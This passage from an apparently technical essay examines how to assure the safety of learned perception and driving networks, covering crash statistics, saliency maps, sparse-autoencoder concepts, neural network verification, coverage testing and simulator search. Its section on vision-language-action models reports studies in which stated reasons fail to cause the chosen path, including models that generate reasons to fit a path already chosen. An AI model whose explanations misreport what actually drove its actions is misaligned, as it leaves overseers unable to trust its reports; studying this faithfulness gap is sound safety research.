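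The roads may also change. Waymo's cities have little snow, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Developers can restrict where the car drives and watch for distribution shift. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every stop a car makes because it can't continue safely and the driver hasn't taken over. If these stops cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. This limits the harm from a wrong assumption, but only after the problem has appeared on the road.

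Averages can also hide risks to small groups. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on only three crashes. The interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be far lower than the human rate or more than three times as high. Waymo's larger data set has 9 crashes with injured cyclists where human drivers would have had about 65. The additional miles largely resolve the uncertainty about cyclists as a whole, but neither comparison has separate figures for children or wheelchair users. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that such aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

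A car could injure more cyclists and still achieve a positive risk balance if it injured fewer people in other cars. Developers could set a separate limit for each group, but each limit needs its own evidence. If one pedestrian in 20 is a child, showing the same failure rate for children takes 20 times as many pedestrian encounters on ordinary roads as showing it for pedestrians overall.

### From a fleet to a component

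Waymo's crash record is evidence about complete cars in particular cities. It doesn't show how often their cameras miss a pedestrian, because a car may still avoid a crash if another sensor detects the person, it is already driving slowly, or the pedestrian steps back. Many crashes also have little to do with perception; in 13 of the 64 Waymo crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the robotaxi. Critics quoted by Infobae argue that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

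A supplier couldn't use a low crash rate in one fleet as proof that its pedestrian detector is safe in another car. If only the first car has lidar, a missed detection that was harmless there might be fatal in the second.

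## Whether explanations of a network can stand in for traceability

A supplier who cannot rely on a fleet's crash record has to show how the detector meets its requirements. For ordinary code, ISO 26262 requires traceability. An assessor who wants to know how SMIRK recognises an imminent collision can open the time-to-collision program and find the line that compares the result with four seconds. If an engineer changes the four to a three, the program reacts about a second later. The assessor can also trace each line back to the requirement it serves. Mohseni and colleagues add that coding guidelines ban unreachable code, because it serves no requirement.

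None of the 7.5 million weights in SMIRK's pedestrian network corresponds to a requirement in this way. Some researchers have tried to make up for this with explanations that highlight pixels, name concepts inside the network or describe in words why it produced an output. Others build networks with parts that people can read.

### Which pixels matter

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influence a network's output. In the simplest version, a computer calculates how the output score *S* changes with each pixel of the image *x*:

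E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A large value means a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The map describes only small changes to one image, so it does not show what the score would be if the pedestrian stood three metres further left.

Engineers at Nvidia used another method, VisualBackProp, on PilotNet, an early end-to-end network that turned a front-camera image into a steering command. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, followed by three layers that turn those patterns into steering. Each convolutional layer produces feature maps, grids that record where in the image each pattern occurs. VisualBackProp averages the maps in each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below,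 and multiplies the two. It repeats this down to the original image, so a region stays bright only if it is active in every convolutional layer.

The bright regions were mostly sensible. They included lane lines and the lower parts of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. On a road without markings, the parked cars were bright, and on another, the grass at the edge was. A half-hidden construction vehicle was also bright, although the team believed the training images contained nothing like it. *VisualBackProp* (2016) shows lane markings gradually appearing in such maps as a steering network trains.

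However, the calculation uses none of the weights in PilotNet's last three layers. Scrambling those weights would make the steering useless but leave the map unchanged. The map therefore shows which patterns the network detects, but not how it uses them to steer.

Bojarski and colleagues partly closed this gap with an experiment. They widened the bright regions by 30 pixels, shifted them sideways and left the rest of the image in place. Over 200 images, the steering command changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that something in the bright regions controlled the steering. The experiment doesn't show whether it was the lane lines, cars or grass, because they all moved together.

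### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two general tests. The first compares a trained network's maps before and after its weights are replaced with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The second compares the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. The network trained on shuffled labels can only guess on new images, so if the two sets of maps look alike, they cannot be explaining what the properly trained network learned.

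| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the score changes with each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Measures how the score changes with the last convolutional layer's feature maps | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back | Failed; scrambling the weights barely changed the map |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two | Failed in the same way |
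| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Multiply gradients by the image itself | Mixed; the object's outline survived, but the positive and negative values no longer matched |

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training. An assessor could therefore mistake a crisp outline of a pedestrian for proof that the network responds to pedestrians, when the outline is already in the photograph.

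The results for particular methods are less settled than the table suggests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. The paper does not dispute that a map which ignores the model is useless for debugging it. A carmaker would have to run the tests on its own network and task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to detectors. Even then, a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, not how the network decides.

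Missed pedestrians are a further problem because the network draws no box around them, so there is no detection to explain. Developers can still study a miss in a test image where someone has marked the pedestrian, but on the road nobody knows that the miss has occurred.

### A debugging aid or safety evidence

Varshney and Alemzadeh don't count explanations added after a model is trained as inherently safe design. They prefer a model that people can understand, even if it scores somewhat lower on standard tests. Mohseni and colleagues do count such explanations, but observed that developers mainly use them to improve their networks. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 likewise lists them among its training measures. Mohseni and colleagues also trained a second network to predict a steering network's errors from its saliency maps.

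The case for explanations as supporting evidence is stronger than Varshney and Alemzadeh's objection implies, because an assurance argument can combine many inconclusive pieces of evidence. Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to analyse why each test passed, to rule out accidental success. For example, if SMIRK's network detects a pedestrian and the saliency map highlights the person's shadow, the developers can erase the shadow and run the image again. If the detection disappears, the network passed the test for a bad reason, which the developers could not have learned from its score.

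Here the map only suggests an experiment, and the experiment supplies the evidence. A wrong map wastes some time but does not put a false claim into the safety argument. Using maps for reassurance is dangerous because even a thousand maps that highlight the pedestrian are weak evidence about the next image, and they may stop the developers from looking for the shadow.

### Concepts inside the planner

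Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a saliency map shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not what the network has learned to represent there. A highlighted parked car could matter as an obstacle or, as on PilotNet's unmarked road, as a sign of the road's edge. Concept-based explanations are meant to distinguish these cases.

The main difficulty is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activity of the larger one, can separate them:

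x ≈ Dz

Here *x* is a list of *d* activation values from inside the planner. *D* is a dictionary of *m* patterns, with *m* larger than *d*, and *z* records how strongly each pattern is present. Training forces most of the values in *z* to be zero, so that a few patterns account for each scene. People name a pattern by looking at the scenes that activate it most.

Motzkus and Bernhard inserted such a dictionary into planners that score many candidate paths and choose one. They set one concept at a time to its average value and measured how much the scores for collisions, traffic lights and progress changed. Suppressing concepts associated with faulty driving made the planners better at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. Unlike a saliency map, the dictionary can be used to change the driving, because its concepts are directions in the planner's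 own calculation, even though researchers name them afterwards.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a planner that uses one camera, the car's past motion and a route instruction. The features fell into four groups: left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. From these groups alone, they could recover the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. The high rate is less impressive because the instruction was one of the planner's inputs.

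Their other experiments are more informative. When they edited an image to change a traffic light or a stop sign, particular features responded. When they turned individual features up or down, the planned path curved or slowed by a predictable amount. To measure the sources of variation in the features, they combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two driving histories. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds depended only on the instruction and the car's own motion, whereas an assessor tracing a requirement about pedestrians needs features that depend on the image.

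The formula is also only approximate. If a dictionary reproduces, say, 90% of the variation in a planner's activity, the other 10% is unexplained and may still affect the path. An assessor would not accept ordinary code with a tenth of its lines hidden.

### Networks with readable parts

Developers can avoid some of this work by designing interpretable parts from the start. Motzkus and Bernhard mention a planner with separate internal representations of the drivable area, the lane markings and other road users. Developers can then at least link a requirement such as "stay on the drivable area" to an obvious part of the planner.

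Whether the readable picture is the right place to look for traceability depends on what else the planning stage receives. If it also receives thousands of unlabelled camera features, it can learn to steer from those alone, and the picture may then be accurate but have no effect on the car. Developers can rule this out by giving the planner only the readable picture, but the planner then loses any information the picture leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road. This restriction was workable for Valentin's runway network because its task involved only two quantities. City driving involves far more, so Varshney and Alemzadeh's preference for readable models would mean losing more information there.

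### Driving models that give reasons in words

Vision-language-action models take camera images and produce both text and a path for the car. For example, one of Nvidia's Alpamayo models may output an explanation that the car will nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane, followed by a path. Such an explanation does not always make the path traceable. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that some designs produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features, so the path does not depend on the text.

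*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic faithfulness as a real connection between a model's reasoning and its path. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning, the path must turn right, and the original scene must not be able to restore the old path by another route. A weaker property, behavioural faithfulness, requires only that the scene, the reasons and the path agree with one another. Every mechanistically faithful model meets this requirement, but so does a model that computes its path first and then generates a reason to fit it.

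Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with different parts of the information missing. The table gives their planning scores over three seconds for models built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters:

| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.56 |
| The same, without reasoning | 92.58 |
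| Motion and route data only | 92.92 |
| Everything, but with a contradictory decision inserted into the reasoning | 92.39 |
| Images and reasoning, without motion and route data | 54.56 |

The third row also shows a limit of the test. A model without a camera scores 92.92, so the scenes can't have required much visual information, and reasoning might matter more in harder ones. Song and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment, where they mirrored the car's recorded sideways motion so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still fitted the images while the path followed the false history.

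Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested models that other teams had released. They changed the meaning of a model's own reasons, for instance from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. As a yardstick they used the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the unedited path ended on the side that the text announced. The results for three models on the same set of 349 driving events were:

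| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of changing the reasons, relative to blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 1–10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 2–15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 14–19% |

AutoVLA's paths agreed best with its reasons but depended on them least, possibly because its driving instruction determines both the paths and the reasons. On a second data set, its paths ended on the side given in its reasons in 187 of 202 scenes, and changing the reasons also had little effect. Alpamayo-1.5's reasons had the most influence on its paths, but the paths ended on the stated side less than half the time. An assessor who compared text with paths would approve AutoVLA's reasons and reject Alpamayo-1.5's, but would learn little about whether the reasons caused the paths.

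Both measures have weaknesses. A car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right, which may account for some of Alpamayo's poor agreement. Blanking the cameras is also a severe yardstick, because it moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average, whereas the correct response to a different nudge might be a metre or less. The distance does not show whether the path moved in the direction given in the new text. So the stated reasons have some causal effect on Alpamayo-1.5's driving, but nobody could rely on it to drive as the text describes.

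In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tried this on only one scene. They also asked 13 models what causes a car to stop or go, and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the accuracy of the models' answers and the error in their paths. A model that explains traffic well may therefore drive badly, but this result doesn't show whether any one model acts on its own explanation.

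Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the objects given as reasons in the models' explanations, and the new explanations no longer mentioned them. The explanations therefore depended on the images, which is useful to a developer. However, the new path did not always match the new explanation.

Training can improve the agreement between a model's explanations and its driving. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model when its description of the scene, its justification, its chosen manoeuvre and its path were consistent. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its average path error was about 4% higher. Google's Gemini model both labelled the examples behind the reward and judged the consistency, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

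The researchers then inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and planned a suitable response because of it in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Both rates are very low, and the difference, about five scenes versus three, is too small to establish that the training helped.

Developers could also make the reasons easier to check. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) notes that free text is hard to convert into constraints that a machine can verify. It uses fixed fields instead, which simple rules can compare with the chosen manoeuvre. The rules can catch a model that writes "yield" and chooses to accelerate, but they can't detect when a model yields for a reason unrelated to what it wrote. But according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, writing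 out long reasons takes too long for real-time driving, so some developers move the reasoning into the network's hidden states, where an assessor has no text to read.

### What would count as traceability

Suppose that a planner must slow down for a pedestrian who is about to cross, and its developers claim that one internal feature represents such pedestrians. To trace the requirement to that feature, they would need three experiments:

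1. **Change the scene.** Add and remove pedestrians in the images. The feature should follow, including for children, people in dark clothes and every kind of weather in the operational design domain.
2. **Switch the feature on.** In a scene without pedestrians, the planner should now slow down.
3. **Switch the feature off.** With a pedestrian still in view, the planner should no longer slow down.

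Gagvani and colleagues' edits of traffic lights and adjustments of braking are early versions of the first two experiments. The third tests for a bypass. If the planner still slows down, it has a second way of detecting the danger. That may well make the car safer, but the explanation is incomplete until the developers have found the second way too. The same experiments would work for a readable map or a sentence of reasoning.

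The result would still be weaker traceability than an assessor gets from code. An assessor can read the line with the four-second limit once and see that it applies to every input, whereas the experiments cover only the scenes that the developers try. If the developers tested 3,000 randomly chosen scenes and found no exceptions, they could conclude with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule, that exceptions occur in fewer than one scene in 1,000. They would need such a sample for each requirement, and a new one whenever they retrained the network, because retraining might move the feature.

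## Whether a driving network can be specified, proved or fully tested

A mathematical proof would not have this weakness, because it covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. According to Mohseni and colleagues, a proof needs a system, an environment and a property that the system must have in that environment. For SMIRK's pedestrian network, the system is easy to state because all its weights are on file. The property and the environment are difficult to state, because a full statement would have to define a pedestrian and every image a camera could take on a country road.

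### Rules for part of the task

Salay and colleagues point out that the specification is missing at only one level. "Identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement at the top level, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also write precise requirements for the data, such as how many images must show children, and check the collected images against them. But they have no rule between these two levels for deciding whether any given grid of pixels shows a pedestrian.

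Partial specifications cover some of this ground. To check the height limit on pedestrians, for example, software has to convert pixels into metres. If a camera has a focal length of *f* pixels, a box *h* pixels high at a distance of *d* metres corresponds to a height of

H = h · d / f

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a bounding box 120 pixels high at 20 metres corresponds to an object 2.4 metres tall. The height check uses the distance measured by the radar, so a 10% error in the distance causes a 10% error in the height. The height limit is also a judgement. Salay and colleagues suggested 9 feet (2.7 metres), and the later report lowered it to 8 feet (2.4 metres). An adult with a child on their shoulders can exceed the lower limit, so a strict filter could reject a correct detection.

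Invariances can also be stated exactly. Mohseni and colleagues cite work that breaks down common image distortions into 12 of them. For brightness, the network *F* should give the same answer when the same amount *b* is added to every pixel of an image *x*:

F(x + b) = F(x) for every b from −ε to ε

A stricter version, local robustness, lets each pixel change by up to ε independently of the others.

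Other partial specifications limit how detections can change over time. At ten images per second, someone running at 5 metres per second moves half a metre between images, so a detected pedestrian who jumps four metres sideways from one image to the next, or disappears from an open road, indicates an error. The rule needs exceptions, such as when a person walks behind a parked van, and it cannot catch a network that never detects the person.

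Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Temporal logic suits decisions better than perception. The rule "stay behind the line until the light is green" is exact once the software knows where the line is and what colour the light is. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes work that checks a vehicle's decisions against traffic rules in this form. Checking only the decisions assumes that the software has the position of the line and the colour of the light right.

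### How a verifier looks for a proof

Verifiers work best on networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes max(0, z), so it leaves a positive number unchanged (the ReLU is "on") and turns a negative one into zero (the ReLU is "off"). Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network becomes a single linear formula, which standard software can check quickly.

A satisfiability-based verifier searches for a counterexample. Engineers give it the network, the permitted inputs and the opposite of what they want to prove, such as "the steering angle changes by more than 30 degrees". The verifier works through combinations of neurons being on or off and discards those that contradict the constraints. If none remains, no counterexample exists and the property is proved. If one remains, the developers get an image on which the network fails.

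Bound propagation takes the range of each input and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer, through to the output. The resulting output range always contains the true one but may be wider. If every value in it satisfies the property, the property is proved.

A network with two ReLUs shows where the extra width comes from. Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This is the absolute value of *x*, so *y* really lies between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2. The claim is true, but this calculation does not prove it, because it ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same *x* and cannot both be 1. The remedy is to split the input at zero and treat each half separately:

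| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Both halves stay below 1.5, which completes the proof.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, reduced the need for splits by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. When the input *z* of a ReLU lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, a straight line bounds its output from above:

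ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels the *x*, so *y* is at most 1 and no split is necessary. The terms rarely cancel so neatly in larger networks, and the errors grow from layer to layer. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues' lines made the output ranges about half as wide as simple intervals did. To reduce the remaining error, their program, Neurify, still had to split ReLUs into an "on" case and an "off" case, starting with those that affected the output most.

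Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so ten give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. A well-known network for avoiding collisions between aircraft has 300 ReLUs, which give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Many combinations never occur. In the example above, the two ReLUs cannot both be on. If the input can change only slightly, most ReLUs in a network stay on or stay off throughout. A wider range of inputs leaves more of them undecided, so a verifier may fail on a small network when the input can change a lot, even if it can handle a huge network when the change is tiny.

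Splitting the input ranges instead, as in the table, works when there are few inputs. The aircraft network has five, and halving the range of each gives 32 parts. Halving the range of each of the 30,000 numbers in a small colour image would give 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ parts.

### Why exact verification is NP-hard

Researchers have not simply overlooked a faster method. A network can encode a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT, which consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

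ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. Adding up one such unit per clause gives zero only if all the clauses hold. A few more ReLUs can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The statement "no permitted input brings the sum to zero" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

Exact verification is therefore NP-hard. A method that could verify every network in polynomial time, with a running time that grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, would also give polynomial-time solutions to 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP, and nobody has found such a method.

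NP-hardness, however, concerns the worst case. A yearly competition for verifiers includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four entrants solved all of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular driving network is too hard to verify.

### From 10,000 units to 138 million weights

Mohseni and colleagues report that Neurify could handle networks of about 10,000 nodes. The figure comes from a steering network with 10,276 ReLUs, similar in design to one of Nvidia's. Wang and colleagues used Neurify to check 220 properties of this network, allowing an hour for each. It proved 80, found counterexamples to 82 and ran out of time on the other 58.

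Neurify proved the property for all ten test images when all pixels became brighter or darker together by up to 10 units, but it found a counterexample for every image when each pixel could change independently by up to 10 units. The property was also lenient, because it allowed the steering angle to change by up to 30 degrees. It compared the new angle with the network's output for the unchanged image, so the network could satisfy it even if that original angle was wrong.

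Verifiers have since become much stronger. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 16 regular sets of problems. There were 24 a year later, with 3,373 properties in total, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It proved 1,982 of the properties and refuted 1,182. Its results on some of the sets were:

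| Network | Numbers in the input | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million weights | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector based on YOLO | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million weights | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Distance to a car in generated images, up to 68 million weights | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

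The aircraft network shows how much verification has improved. The first attempts took anywhere from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property.

VGG16 has about 18 times as many weights as SMIRK's pedestrian network, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. The 18 properties for VGG16 covered changes ranging from one pixel to every pixel. The traffic-sign classifiers are far smaller, yet no verifier proved any property of them. Their weights are all +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy in a car. One of them recognises 96% of German signs in an ordinary test, but that figure does not measure how it handles slightly altered images. For most of the images and sizes of change in the competition, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that the classifier got wrong.

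The YOLO network is the closest of these to a pedestrian detector. Its property requires that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence after small changes to the image. This rules out a missed detection on images close to the original, but it doesn't rule out extra boxes around things that aren't there, which cause ghost braking. The images are also only 52 by 52 pixels. With a lens that covers 50 degrees, a person 1.8 metres tall would be little more than one pixel high at 80 metres, the distance at which SMIRK has to detect them.

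Competitions also use selected problems. For a broader picture, one entrant ran α,β-CROWN on several classifiers trained to be provably robust, using 10,000 small test photographs of ten kinds of object for each. One network classified 83.5% of them correctly, and the verifier proved the answer stable for 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For another network, trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These changes are barely visible, and the objects are easier to tell apart than a pedestrian and a post in the rain.

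### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in the regular part of the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and the weakest entrant did so 955 times. Vibecheck, which came second, made no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

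Rounding can also lead verification tools to conflicting results. On a network for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 34 properties and counterexamples to the remaining 16. Two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one property had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The organisers penalised neither. Judging by their rules, the likely reason is that computers round numbers differently depending on the order of the calculation, so an input right on the edge of a violation can fall on either side. The organisers therefore give full marks for a counterexample that fails by less than 0.0001, but do not use it to overrule a proof.

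In a car, the same network runs on a different chip that rounds differently, so developers would need a margin around any property they prove. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### A proof near one image and a whole road

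ISO 26262 requires evidence that a unit meets its specification, and ISO 21448 requires the risk to be acceptable wherever the function operates. A proof of local robustness establishes far less, only that one answer stays the same for small changes to one image. Another set of problems in the competition concerns an indoor camera that moves forwards or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, which a car at 70 km/h covers in half a microsecond. It would take 50,000 such proofs to cover one metre of straight driving past a scene in which nothing else moved.

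Even a complete chain of such proofs would not show that the network's original answer was right. Someone has recorded the correct answer for a test image, so a proof can extend that answer to images close to it, but no such record exists for what a car encounters on the road. If the network overlooks a person in fog, a verifier could prove that it also overlooks them when the fog gets slightly brighter.

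Researchers have found two ways to make claims about more than the neighbourhood of an image. The first replaces pixels with a description of the scene. In the last row of the table above, a generator network produces a camera image of a car ahead from five numbers, one for the distance to the car and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. By checking the two networks together, a verifier can prove that the estimate stays close to the truth for every distance and setting in a continuous range. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of 21 ranges and refuted it for 12. *Testing Between the Test Cases* similarly aims to prove how a network steers in conditions nobody has driven in. However, a proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and nobody can prove that these include every real one.

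The second way is to verify control instead of perception. A controller may need only a few inputs, such as speed, distance and angle, so a verifier can cover all their possible values. One set in the competition has between two and six such quantities per task. The task is to prove that a system starting anywhere in a safe region never leaves it. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, half of them with a proof. This is much closer to what the standards require. For a car like SMIRK, such a proof might show that it always brakes in time if it is given the pedestrian's correct position. The proof would not cover the pedestrian network, which most needs evidence.

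### Covering branches and covering neurons

When engineers cannot prove that a system is correct, they test it, and they need to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary code, ISO 26262 uses structural coverage. For example, SMIRK's time-to-collision program branches on whether the result is below four seconds, so one test on each side of that threshold covers both outcomes.

The strictest measure that Mohseni and colleagues list, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition changes the decision by itself. Suppose a car brakes only if it detects a pedestrian, the image check passes and no rule rejects the result. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one in which all three hold, and three in which a different condition fails each time while the other two hold.

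Full coverage doesn't prove that code is right. If a programmer forgot to handle a case, there is no branch for it and coverage can still be 100%. But an uncovered branch is useful, because an engineer can read its condition and write a test that reaches it.

Neuron coverage carries this idea over to networks. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

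A ReLU resembles a branch because it treats positive and negative inputs differently. In the small network above, the tests x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 together activate both neurons and give full coverage. But in a large network, a few varied images may activate most of the neurons individually while reaching almost none of the combinations that determine the output. These combinations are the same cases that multiply in a proof, so testing all of them is just as infeasible. Mohseni and colleagues describe a compromise, modelled on condition/decision coverage, that limits the number of tests by searching for inputs that meet a narrower set of conditions.

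An uncovered neuron is also less informative than an uncovered branch. It has no readable condition, so the engineer can't tell from it whether to photograph a cyclist or a snowy road.

There is little evidence that tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults. DeepXplore, the tool that introduced the measure, searches for images that both activate new neurons and make several networks disagree. Its developers found that this combined search could improve a network's accuracy. But disagreement is itself a sign of error, so the improvement may have come from searching for disagreement. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers would have to compare test sets of the same size but different coverage by how many faults they find. Mohseni and colleagues' survey describes no such comparison. Without one, high coverage is a poor reason to stop testing, although very low coverage may still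 indicate that the test images are too alike.

Differential testing compares the outputs of several networks on the same images, so people don't have to label every image. Labeling millions of them by hand would be expensive. If three networks detect a pedestrian and a fourth does not, someone can check just that image. If all four miss the pedestrian, the comparison does not reveal the error.

### Searching a simulator for collisions

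A simulator stores each pedestrian's position, so nobody has to label anything. It also lets engineers specify the behaviour of the car instead of the network. Although "pedestrian" is hard to define, they can state "do not hit anyone" precisely because a pedestrian in a simulator is an object with that name.

VerifAI, a toolkit that Mohseni and colleagues describe, uses this to look for failures systematically. It has four parts:

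1. A model of the surroundings reduces each scene to a list of features, such as the pedestrian's starting point, speed and clothing.
2. A search program chooses values for these features, aiming for scenes that violate the specification.
3. A monitor measures how close each simulated drive came to a violation.
4. An analysis looks for patterns in the failures.

The search uses the measurement from the third step to choose the next test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car stops 12 metres short of a pedestrian who starts 40 metres away, and 5 metres short of one who starts 30 metres away. Both drives pass, but the gap is shrinking, so 25 metres is a sensible next test. Random tests would mostly cover scenes where the car has plenty of room.

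A related method by some of the same researchers focuses on perception errors that lead to a violation by the whole system. Missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement may not matter, but missing one directly ahead five times in a row probably does. This makes better use of testing time than giving equal weight to every image the network gets wrong.

Searching for collisions still requires a specification, though a less demanding one. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. The search will therefore return many scenes in which someone steps out 15 metres ahead and no driver could have stopped in time. SMIRK's two simulated collisions, in which the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres away, may have been of this kind. Developers need a rule for deciding which collisions the car should have avoided before the search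 can be of much use.

A search that finds nothing is not a proof either, and the verification competition indicates how much a search can miss. On a network that classifies sentences, the best verifiers found 662 counterexamples. SobolBox, a tool that only tries inputs and checks the outputs, found 203 of them. A simple tool that also used the network's gradients, which indicate how each input affects the output, found all 662. But on networks where researchers had deliberately hidden counterexamples well, the same simple tool found none and α,β-CROWN found 45. A driving simulator usually provides no gradients, so a search in one is more like SobolBox's. The number of failures it finds also depends on where it looks, so that number does not give the failure rate in normal traffic.

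Mohseni and colleagues call the transfer of simulation results to real roads questionable, because simulated scenes differ from real ones and a camera network may react to differences that a person would not notice. They mention early work that uses simulated failures to design tests with real vehicles. This is sensible, since a team can stage a scene that the car failed in simulation on a test track and see whether it fails there too. But the team would not normally recheck scenes that the car passed, even though it may have passed only because a simulated pedestrian was too clean or too well lit. Developers who want to rely on those passes would have to stage a random sample of them on the track as well.

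## Whether robustness training provides a safety margin

A detector that finds every pedestrian in clean, well-lit simulated images may still miss people in the rain. Structural engineers build in reserve strength for conditions they cannot test, so a beam that carries 10 tonnes may be able to bear 30. Machine-learning researchers try to train networks to cope with bad weather, unfamiliar places and damaged images. Whether this training provides a safety margin depends partly on what "safety margin" means.

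### Two definitions of the margin

Mohseni and colleagues define the margin as the difference between a network's performance in training and on the road. A larger margin usually means more safety, as with a beam, but under this definition it means less. The definition also doesn't account for how well the network performed in training.

Varshney and Alemzadeh stay closer to engineering. They would choose the model whose worst shortfall from the best possible model is smallest across a set of conditions. In the table below, B is the detector that came out ahead in the earlier fog example, and C is an equally invented detector that is mediocre in all weather:

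| | Best possible | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
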